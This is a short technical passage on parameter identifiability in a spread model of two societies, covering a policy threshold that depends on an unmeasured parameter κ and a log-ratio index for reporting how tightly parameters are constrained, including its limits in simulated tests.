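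The ambiguity between societies A and B is more dangerous, because they respond differently to the same policy. With g and δ fixed, every pair of κ and β that satisfies κ × (0.5755 − β) = 0.0755 gives the same initial spread. Cutting e by 0.1 reverses the spread if κ is above about 0.5, but not otherwise. A modeller should report this threshold alongside the best estimate, so that a government can see how much the advice depends on an unmeasured number.

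Karami and colleagues propose an index for reporting such uncertainty: divide the upper end of a parameter's confidence interval by the lower end, then take the base-10 logarithm. If the data are consistent with any κ from 0.2 to 1, the index is log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.70. They call a parameter tightly constrained below 0.1, weakly constrained from 0.1 to 1, and poorly constrained above 1. By this standard κ is only weakly constrained, and the advice on automation reverses within its range.

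The index describes one parameter at a time, so it does not show that a low κ must go with a low β. A low index value can also be misleading. In the simulated tests, 104 combinations of model, parameter and type of noise counted as tightly constrained, but in 27 of them the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Those tests fitted each simulated outbreak with the same equations that generated it, an advantage that nobody modelling a real society will have.
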